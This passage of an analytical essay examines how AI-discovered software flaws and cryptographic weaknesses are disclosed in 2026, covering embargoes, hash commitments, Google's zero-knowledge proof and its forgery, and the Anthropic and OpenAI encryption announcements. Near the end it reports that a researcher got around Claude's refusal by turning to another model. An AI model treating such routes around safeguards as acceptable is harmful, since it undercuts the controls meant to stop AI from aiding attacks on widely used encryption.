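2. Some of the affected organisations get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for example, and a security company might write a filter that blocks the attack.
3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP these included White House offices, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and international partners.
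4. Once the fix and the publication date are fairly settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help people to install it.

The maintainers decide who hears about a flaw early. They consider whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant receives only what its job requires, ranging from the signs of an attack in network logs to a working exploit. A lab might apply the same practice to a dangerous capability by writing separate reports for different readers.

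OpenAI accepts that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". Under the plan, the responders reconsider the date if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it, a public patch reveals it, or repairs stall so long that waiting endangers users.

In the second and fourth stages, the risk of a leak grows with every organisation the maintainers tell. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of leaking the secret during the embargo, independently of the others. The chance that none of them leaks is about 90% with ten organisations, 50% with 70 and 13% with 200. The real chances are unknown and surely differ between organisations, but PHP's troubles came partly from insiders, since Calif was one of the finders and Chainguard had the fixes before the public did. OpenAI has asked for advice on how to weigh wide notice against the risk of leaks, and on how long an embargo should last.

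The first stage also missed something in the case that inspired it, since the PHP fix was incomplete. But testing a patch with frontier models takes time, and every extra week gives other searchers a chance to find the flaw. OpenAI expects findings of this kind to increase sharply within months. Zorz notes that the preparation time may run short if attackers' AI tools are close behind the models that find the flaws.

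### Thousands of secrets at once

An embargo on a flaw ends when the maintainers publish a fix, so the number of flaws still under embargo depends on how fast maintainers can fix them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and some reports may be duplicates or mistakes.

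If the 217 repairs took the seven months since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, clearing the other 4,866 reports at the same pace would take 13 years. The pace will presumably rise, but nobody would plan an embargo of even two years. If each of those reports had a 1% chance of leaking before its fix, about 49 would leak.

Maintainers are short of time because AI has multiplied the reports they receive. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a program for copying files to online storage, wrote in a forum comment quoted by Willison that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and over 40 in the past month. That is roughly 240 times the old rate. He finds something worth attention in about three-quarters of the reports. The CVE numbers for his fixes used to arrive in two or three days and now take three or four weeks, so he has to release the fixes without them.

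Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team check and group the reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli and colleagues, May 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to repairing them. Madhavapeddy cites the paper and adds, from his own experience, that writing a patch that breaks nothing else takes more work than writing an exploit. He calls for faster patches and releases, which InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) also emphasises. Small volunteer projects most need to follow this advice, but the extra work makes it hardest for them.

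### Most known flaws never get used

Attackers exploit few of the flaws that are publicly disclosed. By mid-November 2026 the public catalogues had gained more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Yet the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Each entry is a hint, since it reveals that a flaw exists and which product has it. If a hint were all an attacker needed, the share should have risen as agents improved.

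Even if attackers use the same share of flaws each year, the number they use grows as the total grows. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws include about 1,400 that attackers use, while the fewer than 50,000 flaws of the year before would have included fewer than 700. The count also covers only exploitation that somebody noticed, and attackers may still exploit flaws recently added to the catalogue.

The average also covers a lot of obscure software that no criminal would bother to attack. A critical flaw in PHP is far more likely to attract attackers than a flaw in a library with a few hundred users, so the 1.4% average should not reassure maintainers of popular software much. But for the obscure library, a long embargo may protect almost nobody, and the effort might be better used to fix the next flaw.

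Speed may also matter less than the fastest cases suggest. In an older essay on his blog, flak, the OpenBSD developer Ted Unangst questions whether embargoes achieve much, because attackers mostly break into systems that missed last week's patch, not this morning's. He offers this as an impression, without figures, and acknowledges that some flaws are so easy to exploit that attacks begin before people have finished reading the announcement. AI agents have probably made more flaws that easy to exploit. But a server that is patched a month late was already exposed when attackers needed a week to work out a flaw from its patch, so an embargo that delays them by another day does little to protect it.

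## Can a lab prove that it has a result without showing how it was done?

During an embargo, outsiders have only the finder's word that a flaw exists. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can give them stronger evidence, and in 2026 people used both for findings about widely used encryption. But outsiders recovered one of the hidden findings in about ten hours and matched the other in about two months.

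### How a commitment works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code that looks random. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, but moving one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its code, or to find two texts with the same code. To commit to a statement, its author publishes the code and keeps the text private. When she releases the text, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the published code.

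Nobody can reverse the function, but an attacker can list the texts the author might have written, hash each one and look for a match. A good graphics card can hash roughly ten billion short texts a second, so a commitment to "yes" or "no" is worthless, and a commitment to the name of one of the 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel is hardly better.

The lab can fix this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, and keeping the string secret until it publishes the text. With a string of 128 random bits, an attacker who had already guessed the text would still have to try up to 3 × 10^38 strings to confirm it. That would take the graphics card about 10^21 years.

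A commitment shows that someone had written a text by a certain date, but not that the text is true. The same person can also commit to several conflicting statements and later open only the one that turned out to be right. Readers therefore need to know how many commitments that person made and what happened to the unopened ones.

### The title that Michael DeBono guessed

In late November 2026, rumours spread that AI had found a way to attack some of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was one of many people who had been briefed on Anthropic's result. He posted a hash of the unpublished paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then recovered the title with the help of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Fable, "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be", according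 to Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*. DeBono's post went up a little over ten hours after Hoskinson's, according to the timestamps encoded in the posts' ID numbers.

The title has 16 words and begins "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms". Technical titles are fairly predictable, and the rumours had given away the subject, so it is easier to guess than it looks. If a language model could narrow each word to four choices, there would be about four billion candidates, which a graphics card can hash in under a second. With ten choices per word, the card would need up to 12 days.

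The hash also let DeBono check whether a guess was right. Someone working from rumours alone might have produced a hundred plausible titles with no way to choose between them. If Hoskinson had added a secret random string to the title before hashing it, only he could have used the hash to check a guess.

The early leak probably did little harm, because Anthropic published the papers the same day and says they pose no real-world risk to today's security (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). But the leaked title named the problem, the kind of method and roughly how fast the method runs. If a finding had to stay secret for months, those details would give others valuable clues about where to search.

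Guessing fails when people try the wrong kind of text. In 2000 the US standards body NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind many digital signatures. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied an unexplained "seed" for many of them, such as a 160-bit string for the curve P-256. Some cryptographers worried about where the seeds came from, and one offered a bounty for the answer. The best-known story was that an NSA employee had hashed a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

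Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the true answer was "just timestamps". A decade has only about 315 million seconds, so a computer could try them all almost instantly. The mystery still lasted a quarter of a century, perhaps because the joke led people to guess phrases.

Some uses of hashing can't rely on a secret random string. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposed hashing the answers to tests of hazardous AI capabilities, much as websites store hashed passwords. People could then check a model's answers without holding the answer key. But anyone checking an answer needs the random string, so it can't be secret. The scheme therefore protects only answers that are hard to guess, which usually excludes one-word answers.

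Carlini and colleagues had also used commitments in April, for unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The text behind such a commitment is normally a full report, often with code that demonstrates the flaw. An attacker who roughly knew the flaw would still have to reproduce thousands of characters exactly. If the text had been a single line naming a program and a file, it would have been easier to guess than Hoskinson's title.

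Opening these commitments could eventually show a sceptic whether the patched 1% of Anthropic's findings resembled the rest. The company would have to open all of them for readers to judge how serious the other flaws were, because if it opened only some, readers couldn't tell whether it had left out the weak ones. Until then, the commitments give a sceptic no further reason to believe the claim.

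### What Google proved in March 2026

A zero-knowledge proof gives the sceptic a reason to believe the claim straight away. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. A friend wants to convince her that they differ without telling her which is which. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them, shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he would have to guess, with about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers she can be confident that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which is red.

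Google's quantum computing group used a more elaborate proof of this kind to announce a more efficient attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet. Each user has a secret key and a public key derived from it. Ordinary computers can't feasibly work out the secret key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do so with Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, but nobody has built such a computer yet.

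Researchers mainly describe the resources such an attack needs by counting logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and their number determines how big the machine must be. Toffoli gates are the most resource-intensive basic operations, and their number largely determines how long the attack takes. The best earlier designs needed either about 1,100 logical qubits and more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, or more than twice as many qubits and about 200 million gates.

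*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), by the group and its academic partners, reports two new designs. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 and 70 million. The paper describes this as roughly a tenfold reduction in the overall computing resources required. The researchers published these figures but withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the quantum computer.

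They did this because attackers could use a detailed design, while defenders mainly need to know how few resources an attack now takes. If cryptocurrency developers overestimate those resources, they may put off moving to safer encryption. Babbush and colleagues compare their approach to coordinated disclosure, in which people who find a flaw sometimes wait longer to reveal it if it is hard to fix. But they also expected cryptocurrency users to distrust an alarming estimate published without evidence.

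The proof covers one step of the attack, called point addition, which accounts for most of its cost. For the smaller design, Google proved that it possesses a circuit with these properties:

- It uses at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli-type gates (averaged over the test runs) and 17 million operations in total.
- It correctly adds points on the curve that Bitcoin uses, for all 9,024 test inputs.
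- The test inputs are pseudo-random numbers calculated from the circuit itself.

The statement for the other design has the same form, with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. The whole attack performs 28 such additions, which take about 76 million gates in the design with fewer qubits. Other steps bring that design's total to about 81 million, below the published limit of 90 million.

Testing 9,024 inputs is enough because a circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99^9024 chance, or about 1 in 2^130, of passing every test. A 1% error rate is acceptable because Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the answers are wrong.

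Far fewer tests would be enough if a stranger chose the inputs and Google had only one attempt, but Google ran the tests privately. It calculated the inputs from the circuit, which prevents anyone from choosing easy ones because changing the circuit changes the inputs. However, a cheat could keep making small changes to a faulty circuit until one version happened to pass. A circuit that was wrong 1% of the time would pass 500 tests about once in 150 attempts, but no feasible amount of computing would find a version that passed all 9,024.

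Google ran the test program inside SP1, software that produces a short proof that a program ran correctly on a hidden input. The proof also includes the circuit's SHA-256 hash, which commits Google to that circuit. The circuit has millions of operations, so unlike a paper's title, it is far too long to guess from its hash. Babbush and colleagues point out that the proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer that could run the attack could also forge the proof.

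The proof doesn't cover some of the paper's most quoted claims. Babbush and colleagues estimate that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and could break a key in about nine minutes once the machine had done the preparatory half of the work. Both estimates depend on assumptions about future hardware and error correction, which readers have to judge as they would in any other paper.

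This kind of proof also requires a result that a program can check. For example, a lab could prove that it has an input that crashes a particular program. It would be much harder to prove that an AI model found the input without human help, which is usually the important claim for a dangerous-capability result, because the proof shows only that the lab has the input.

### The forged proof

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof with better figures than Google's. It passed Google's verification and claimed 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company's researcher Keegan Ryan had found bugs in the program that checks the circuits, and that the company had made no advance in quantum computing.

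One bug let a circuit use resource-intensive gates without the program counting them, and the forged circuit actually contained about six million. Another bug made the task much easier by letting the circuit erase information in a way that a real quantum circuit can't. The underlying mathematics had worked correctly, because it proved only that the program had run and accepted the circuit.

Ryan's total of zero gates was obviously a joke, but he could have chosen any total. If he had claimed 1.8 million, readers could not have told the forgery from a real advance. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. The revised paper also lists new hashes for the circuits, because the authors changed which version of the file they hashed. They say the circuits are the same, and anyone can still check the old hashes against the first release.

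Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust. Readers have to trust compilers, proof software and cryptographers instead of quantum physicists. Ryan found the bugs only because Google had published its checking program with good instructions. A lab that kept its checking program private as well would be asking for much more trust, and anyone who found such bugs could keep using them.

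### How others matched the secret circuits

On 1 June, about two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits that need about 11% fewer gates than Google's but 1.5% more qubits. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, reports that Schrottenloher's paper and code are fully open.

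Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, congratulated him the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he writes that he had planned to publish the details, as he had with similar work. Other people questioned whether that was wise, and the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. But he adds that "we didn't expect the proofs to survive the year".

The authors expected this because they had already published an important component. Quantum circuits for different purposes share basic parts, such as adders and multipliers. The part of point addition that takes the most resources is a multiplication, and Google's researchers had described a way to do it with fewer resources in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (2025), a paper on a different algorithm. Gidney said that anyone could read the group's earlier papers and "put two and two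 together", as Schrottenloher did.

A public contest called ECDSA.Fail then improved on Google's result. More than a hundred people and their AI agents competed to design the most efficient circuit for point addition. An automatic checker scored each entry by multiplying its qubits by its average number of gates, and entrants could build on each other's work. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that entrants had cut the score from 10.75 billion to 1.50 billion by 26 July. Google's better design scores 2.99 billion, based on Google's figures.

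The contest's task was slightly easier than the full attack's, because it supplied one of the two points as an ordinary number. Long and colleagues therefore adapted the winning circuit to the harder task. The adapted circuit gave the right answer on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs, and its score is about a third lower than Google's. They warn that resources are still counted differently for the different designs.

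| Point-addition circuit | Published in 2026 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | March | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | March | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | June | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | June | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| ECDSA.Fail, best score at 26 July (easier task) | July | 1,151 | 1.3 million |
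| ECDSA.Fail, adapted to the full attack | September | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The computing resources needed for the attack have kept falling since then. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (November 2026) lists a design by Initio Intelligence that needs 1,380 qubits and 28 million gates for the whole attack. Google's limit for a machine of similar size was 70 million gates.

### Did the announcement help them?

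Earlier publications probably helped Schrottenloher the most. He was already a specialist who had worked on one of the best earlier designs, which used about 1,100 qubits and a huge number of gates. He also had Google's paper on the multiplication method. In the analogy of the million-line program, he would have read the file containing the answer anyway.

The published figures gave everyone a target and also ruled out some ways of reaching it. In April, before anyone had matched the circuits, Ryan compared Google's number of qubits with what known methods require. One well-known family of methods needed hundreds of extra qubits, so if Google's researchers had used it, they must have found a way around that requirement. Using only the published total and the earlier literature, Ryan had identified a problem worth working on, though not its solution.

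Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the wording of their proof also revealed two general features of their approach. They considered this harmless because nearly all recent designs had the same features. They did not discuss what their names revealed. A reader who knows which team has a secret method knows whose earlier papers to study, and in this case those papers contained the main idea.

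Gidney gives three reasons to expect that such secrets won't last, even when earlier papers don't give them away. First, refusing to share a solution attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks wide publicity could make a hundred times as many people work on a problem. If they all worked independently and equally well, that would shorten an expected wait of ten years to about five weeks. Second, knowing that a solution exists can be enough to help someone find it. He cites George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Third, criminals and governments can learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

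Publicity can't explain much of Schrottenloher's success, because he was already in the field, but it clearly brought in the contestants. Gidney says the point-addition challenge, then in preparation, was a direct consequence of Google's paper. Schrottenloher's design was public before the contest's results came in, so the results don't show how quickly a crowd could have matched Google from the proof alone. The contest was also linked to the original team, since Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation is an author of both papers. Long and colleagues trace the main components of their circuits to published sources, including Google's earlier work.

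Other groups were making progress independently. According to Trail of Bits, a team in China posted a new design that needed few qubits within days of Google's announcement. The team must have done most of that work before it could have heard of Google's result. The July version of *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a full attack that needs only 835 qubits, but about two billion gates. The resources needed for the attack would therefore probably have fallen in 2026 even if Google had said nothing.

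Nobody can know how much longer the secret would have lasted without the 2026 announcement, but the announcement probably saved Schrottenloher months rather than years. Without it, he would still have had the multiplication method and a reason to use it, but perhaps less urgency and no proof that the effort would succeed. A result that depended on an idea absent from the literature might have stayed secret for much longer, even with its figures public. Ivezic therefore seems to go too far in calling it a contradiction, as a general rule, to hide a design while publishing what it achieves.

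Gidney himself now thinks that the benefits of such proofs are negligible and the costs many, and he concludes: "We should just publish openly."

### The circuits that Claude designed in the open

In October, researchers at Harvard and Anthropic took that approach with similar work. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which a language model proposes circuits and a separate program checks and scores them. The model worked on eight tasks from chemistry, physics, optimisation and number theory. In seven, it reduced both the number of qubits and the number of gates below the best published figures. For the eighth, modular inversion, which elliptic-curve attacks rely on, it found a new design with a better balance between qubits and gates.

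Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) says Claude worked "largely on its own". A Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5 and says the search for a point-addition circuit took about 53 hours. People wrote the initial instructions and occasionally asked the model to explore more widely. The researchers released the code and the checking program, so anyone can test the circuits without relying on a cryptographic proof.

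They also had much less to protect than Google did in March. By October, anyone could download circuits for point addition that were better than the ones Google had withheld, so keeping one more design private would hardly have slowed an attacker. Because those circuits were public, the 53 hours don't measure how quickly an AI model could have worked out Google's secret from the announcement alone. To measure that, someone would have to run a model with only what was public on the day of the announcement, then run it again without the announcement.

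AI agents have since taken over more of this work. For *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Claude models did the search and built the circuits under the authors' direction, and the authors checked the results with help from OpenAI's models. A similar secret may therefore last less than Schrottenloher's two months now, at least where a program can score every attempt.

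## What did the cryptography announcements of late 2026 reveal?

Gidney advised publishing openly. In late 2026, Anthropic did so with one cryptographic finding but refused to with another. On 30 November, it released a set of papers with full details on the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet today, but they did not disclose their methods.

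### The papers that Anthropic published in full

A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the lattices used in encryption have hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in so many dimensions, unless you have a secret key. Two US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices with an extra algebraic pattern. The pattern keeps the keys short but may give an attacker something to exploit.

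Anthropic's unreleased models found a way for a quantum computer to exploit the pattern in these lattices. The number of steps grows roughly like n^(log n), where n measures the size of the pattern. If n rises from 256 to 1,024, an attack that takes 2^n steps needs 2^768 times as many steps, while one that takes n^(log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2, needs only 2^36 times as many. Making the lattices bigger therefore adds much less protection against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

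The attack threatens no system in use. Nobody has a quantum computer that could run it, and it would need too much computation even if someone did. Several outside cryptographers had received the results on 16 November, and their group, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its assessment on the day of the release. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that, at the sizes the standards use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far out of reach. Even if the computation an attack needs grows slowly with size, it can start from an enormous number. Keegan Ryan, who had forged the proof about Google's circuits, reached the same conclusion in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026).

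Full publication let experts correct each other quickly. Aaronson first wrote about the result when he had only the guessed title and the rumours, and he concluded that these lattice problems could no longer be considered hard for a quantum computer. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the update he added once he had the papers. The computation the attack needs also grows exponentially with the lattice's rank, so the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that growth.

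The papers also contained good news. Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice encryption with an ordinary computer, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra pattern. Other results in the collection strengthen the theory behind those plainer lattices, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. A bare announcement of "an attack on lattices" would have cast doubt on both kinds.

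The drawback is that anyone can now try to improve the attack. CIRG expects improvements soon but leaves open whether they will make the standards easier to break, whereas Anthropic reportedly thinks the method could not become a practical threat. If the standards do become easier to break, defenders still have time, because an attacker would also need a large quantum computer. Defenders can already reduce the risk by combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, as CIRG recommends.

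Anthropic had followed the same policy in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any production system. If a lab consistently publishes its harmless findings and withholds the others, its silence about a finding also suggests that the finding matters.

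### The order of events

In the first week of December, many people confused the lattice papers with the withheld findings. The dates in the table below help distinguish them, although the first two rows are based on press reports with unnamed sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | AI labs and US officials begin private talks about AI's progress on the mathematics behind encryption |
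| Before the rumours, exact date unknown | The NSA asks labs to pause such research |
| 16 November | Anthropic sends its lattice results to outside cryptographers |
| Late November | Rumours spread that an AI lab has broken a major cipher |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice papers |
| 2 December | The NSA warns of a "significant threat"; a joint statement by three agencies says there is no "immediate and widespread threat"; eight technology companies back faster upgrades |
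| 3 December | The standards body NIST posts a short statement; newspapers report the withheld findings and the request to pause |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the withheld findings |
| 6 December | Axios reports more about the pause and the private talks |

The New York Times was the first to report the NSA's request for a pause. According to its account, as summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA wanted the two companies to stop and to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. At that point neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report.

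In a similar account published later by Axios, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that officials asked for the pause after Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told them that the mathematics was advancing much faster than expected. It is unclear whether all the labs complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work, since the labs are responsible for their own security. Labs can reduce that risk by doing less of the research, but not by withholding findings from publication.

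A pause also has a weakness, since it binds only the labs that agree to it. In their joint statement, the companies don't mention the request, but they defend testing models on cryptography as best practice and point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week against slowing legitimate research.

### What the companies gave away

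The statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published on 5 December is under 400 words long and names no affected scheme. It still discloses four useful facts: the weaknesses exist, they are mathematical, the two companies found them separately, and NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected.

Knowing that a weakness exists gives defenders a reason to spend money on upgrades now. It probably also helps someone searching for the weakness more than an early notice from Project Zero would, because widely used encryption has survived years of expert attack and most teams would have expected to find nothing. A rival team would still have to choose which scheme to attack and how, and might need a model as strong as the unreleased ones.

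"Weakness" is vague, though. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have explained whether the findings only undermine some mathematical assumptions or defeat a scheme completely. VandeHei reports in Axios that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is accurate, the Axios story gave rivals more information than the official statement did, because it suggests that the remaining obstacle is partly money and chips.

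The flaws are mathematical, so defenders know that patching a single program will not remove them. They have to replace the encryption scheme, including in devices whose built-in software is hard or impossible to update. The flaws have also "always existed", so a message recorded years ago may be as exposed as one sent today. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later.

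A searcher learns from the same fact to study the mathematics and ignore programming errors. But the repair doesn't help him. A software patch shows where the flaw was, as in the cohttp case, whereas the remedy here is to switch to standards that NIST had already published because of the threat from quantum computers. Comparing the old scheme with the new one reveals nothing about what the labs found. Defenders can therefore carry out the whole repair in public, which is an advantage over most embargoes.

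Two labs succeeded separately, so defenders have reason to worry that the secret may not last. Anyone searching for a weakness can also be more confident that success did not depend on one company's luck or some peculiarity of its model. It is unclear from the statement whether the labs found the same weakness. If they did, a third team could plausibly find it too, and if they found different ones, there is more than one to find. Even if the labs worked separately, either may have heard a hint about the other's progress.

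The last of the four facts, that the post-quantum standards are safe from these flaws, may help defenders the most relative to how much it helps someone searching for the flaws. Without it, defenders would not know where to move. A searcher can only rule out some places, which he may have thought unlikely anyway. If he had given the new standards a 20% chance of containing the weakness, ruling them out makes every other place just 1.25 times as likely. The companies also ruled out any connection with the lattice papers, which keeps defenders from abandoning good encryption, though it also spares a searcher from starting there.

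The companies withheld the exact discovery dates without giving a reason. The dates could show which generation of models was strong enough and how far apart the two labs' discoveries were. A gap of a few days would suggest that any lab with a similar model could follow quickly. The phrase "in recent months" leaves most of this unclear, although press reports of talks since the summer narrow the timing a little.

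Both companies are also moving their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. American and British authorities had set a goal of the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Because a rushed upgrade is expensive, the new date is better evidence of concern than the wording of the statement. It also suggests how long the companies are willing to rely on the old encryption, though they may simply be setting an example for customers or pleasing the government.

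### Can outsiders believe it?

Anyone can check the lattice papers, but the statement about the withheld findings includes neither a cryptographic commitment nor a zero-knowledge proof of the kind Google used, so the public has to rely on people who have seen or heard the evidence. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that the discovery is new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The NSA had briefed his agency, and it is unclear whether his staff checked the work themselves. Still, the warning could be baseless only if two competing companies and two governments were all wrong or dishonest.

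By 6 December there was no public sign that anyone outside the labs had reproduced the withheld findings, but only one day had passed since the companies' confirmation and four since the NSA's warning. Schrottenloher had much better clues and still needed two months to match Google's circuits. A foreign intelligence service that reproduced the findings would also keep quiet about it.

Both companies are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption, which makes their own products less useful to a follower. In the cohttp case, however, Madhavapeddy got help from a Chinese model when Claude refused, so the safeguards will work only as long as other models cannot do the mathematics.

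### Guesses from official advice

The people who knew the details could not discuss them, so everyone else looked for clues. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes several. The maintainer of a respected encryption library studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred what the discovery might be. Another expert passed on a specific name from a source he considered reliable. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, told readers which kinds of encryption they should assume were affected.

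Outsiders can't tell which of these guesses are right, but like the unreliable rumour in the earlier example, they could save a searcher time even if some are wrong. To avoid giving such clues, an agency could tell everyone to replace all the older schemes in the order they would have used anyway.

The NSA's guidance may have hinted at the discovery. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it told operators to remove several methods not approved for government use. If those methods lacked approval before the discovery, the list reveals less than it seems to. Most of the NSA's other advice, such as inventorying existing encryption and writing the new standards into purchasing contracts, reveals nothing.

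General advice is less useful to defenders, however, because an organisation that uses two older schemes can't tell from it which to replace first. Soghoian fears that organisations will rush their upgrades, without the years of planning and testing that went into the Y2K fixes, and that the upgrades themselves will take important systems down.

### Two messages on one day

The warnings of 2 December confused even specialists. The NSA called the situation a "significant threat" in its own release, but said jointly with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected encryption. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

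The NSA's warning and the joint statement are compatible if you read them closely. The NSA was addressing the owners of systems that hold classified information, which may have to stay secret for decades, and its "significant threat" combined the discoveries with the older danger from quantum computers. The joint statement was about the present risk to everyone, but its denial covered only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, so a worried reader could suspect one that was immediate and narrow. Three days later the companies said more simply that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

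By then the confusion had done some damage. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that cryptocurrency prices had plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies had soared. One US official added that people didn't need to hoard food. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought readers were making too much of the advisories, which he called a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. Cloudflare's chief executive wrote both "Do not underestimate it" and "We're not doomed", according to *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026). That article's headline went well beyond anything the NSA had announced.

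A single statement on 2 December, using the 5 December wording, would probably have prevented much of this. The later version added where the discoveries came from, that they were mathematical, and that they were unrelated to the lattice papers. Defenders badly needed that last fact, since some may have wondered whether the post-quantum standards they were being urged to adopt were the broken ones.

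### Complaints about secrecy and about delay

NIST, which sets the civilian standards, disappointed Soghoian most. Its statement of 3 December names no algorithm, and its reassurance about the post-quantum standards seems to cover only the published lattice work. He also objects to who decides what to disclose. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but he thinks it favors secrecy and doubts that it covers mathematical attacks. The companies say they consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when", but outsiders had no comparable say. The Rupture Brief similarly complains that knowledge of where encryption fails is becoming the private property of two labs and the officials they consult.

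People who favour more caution have the opposite worry, that rivals learn from every paper and statement that AI can now do this kind of work. The NSA apparently wanted less of the research to happen at all. Rivals could learn the same thing even from the harmless lattice result. The security executive Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted by Tangermann, called that result "a harbinger of things to come", because a model that found one attack may find others.

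On 30 November, hours before the lattice papers came out, Aaronson asked why Anthropic had not released the result as soon as the rumours began if it posed no imminent danger. He had personal reasons to ask. When readers of his blog had asked him directly about the rumours, he had refused to lie and confirmed that he had heard something, and hundreds of people then accused him online of spreading rumours. His experience shows that such a secret is hard to keep once many people know it, because an honest person who won't deny a rumour partly confirms it.

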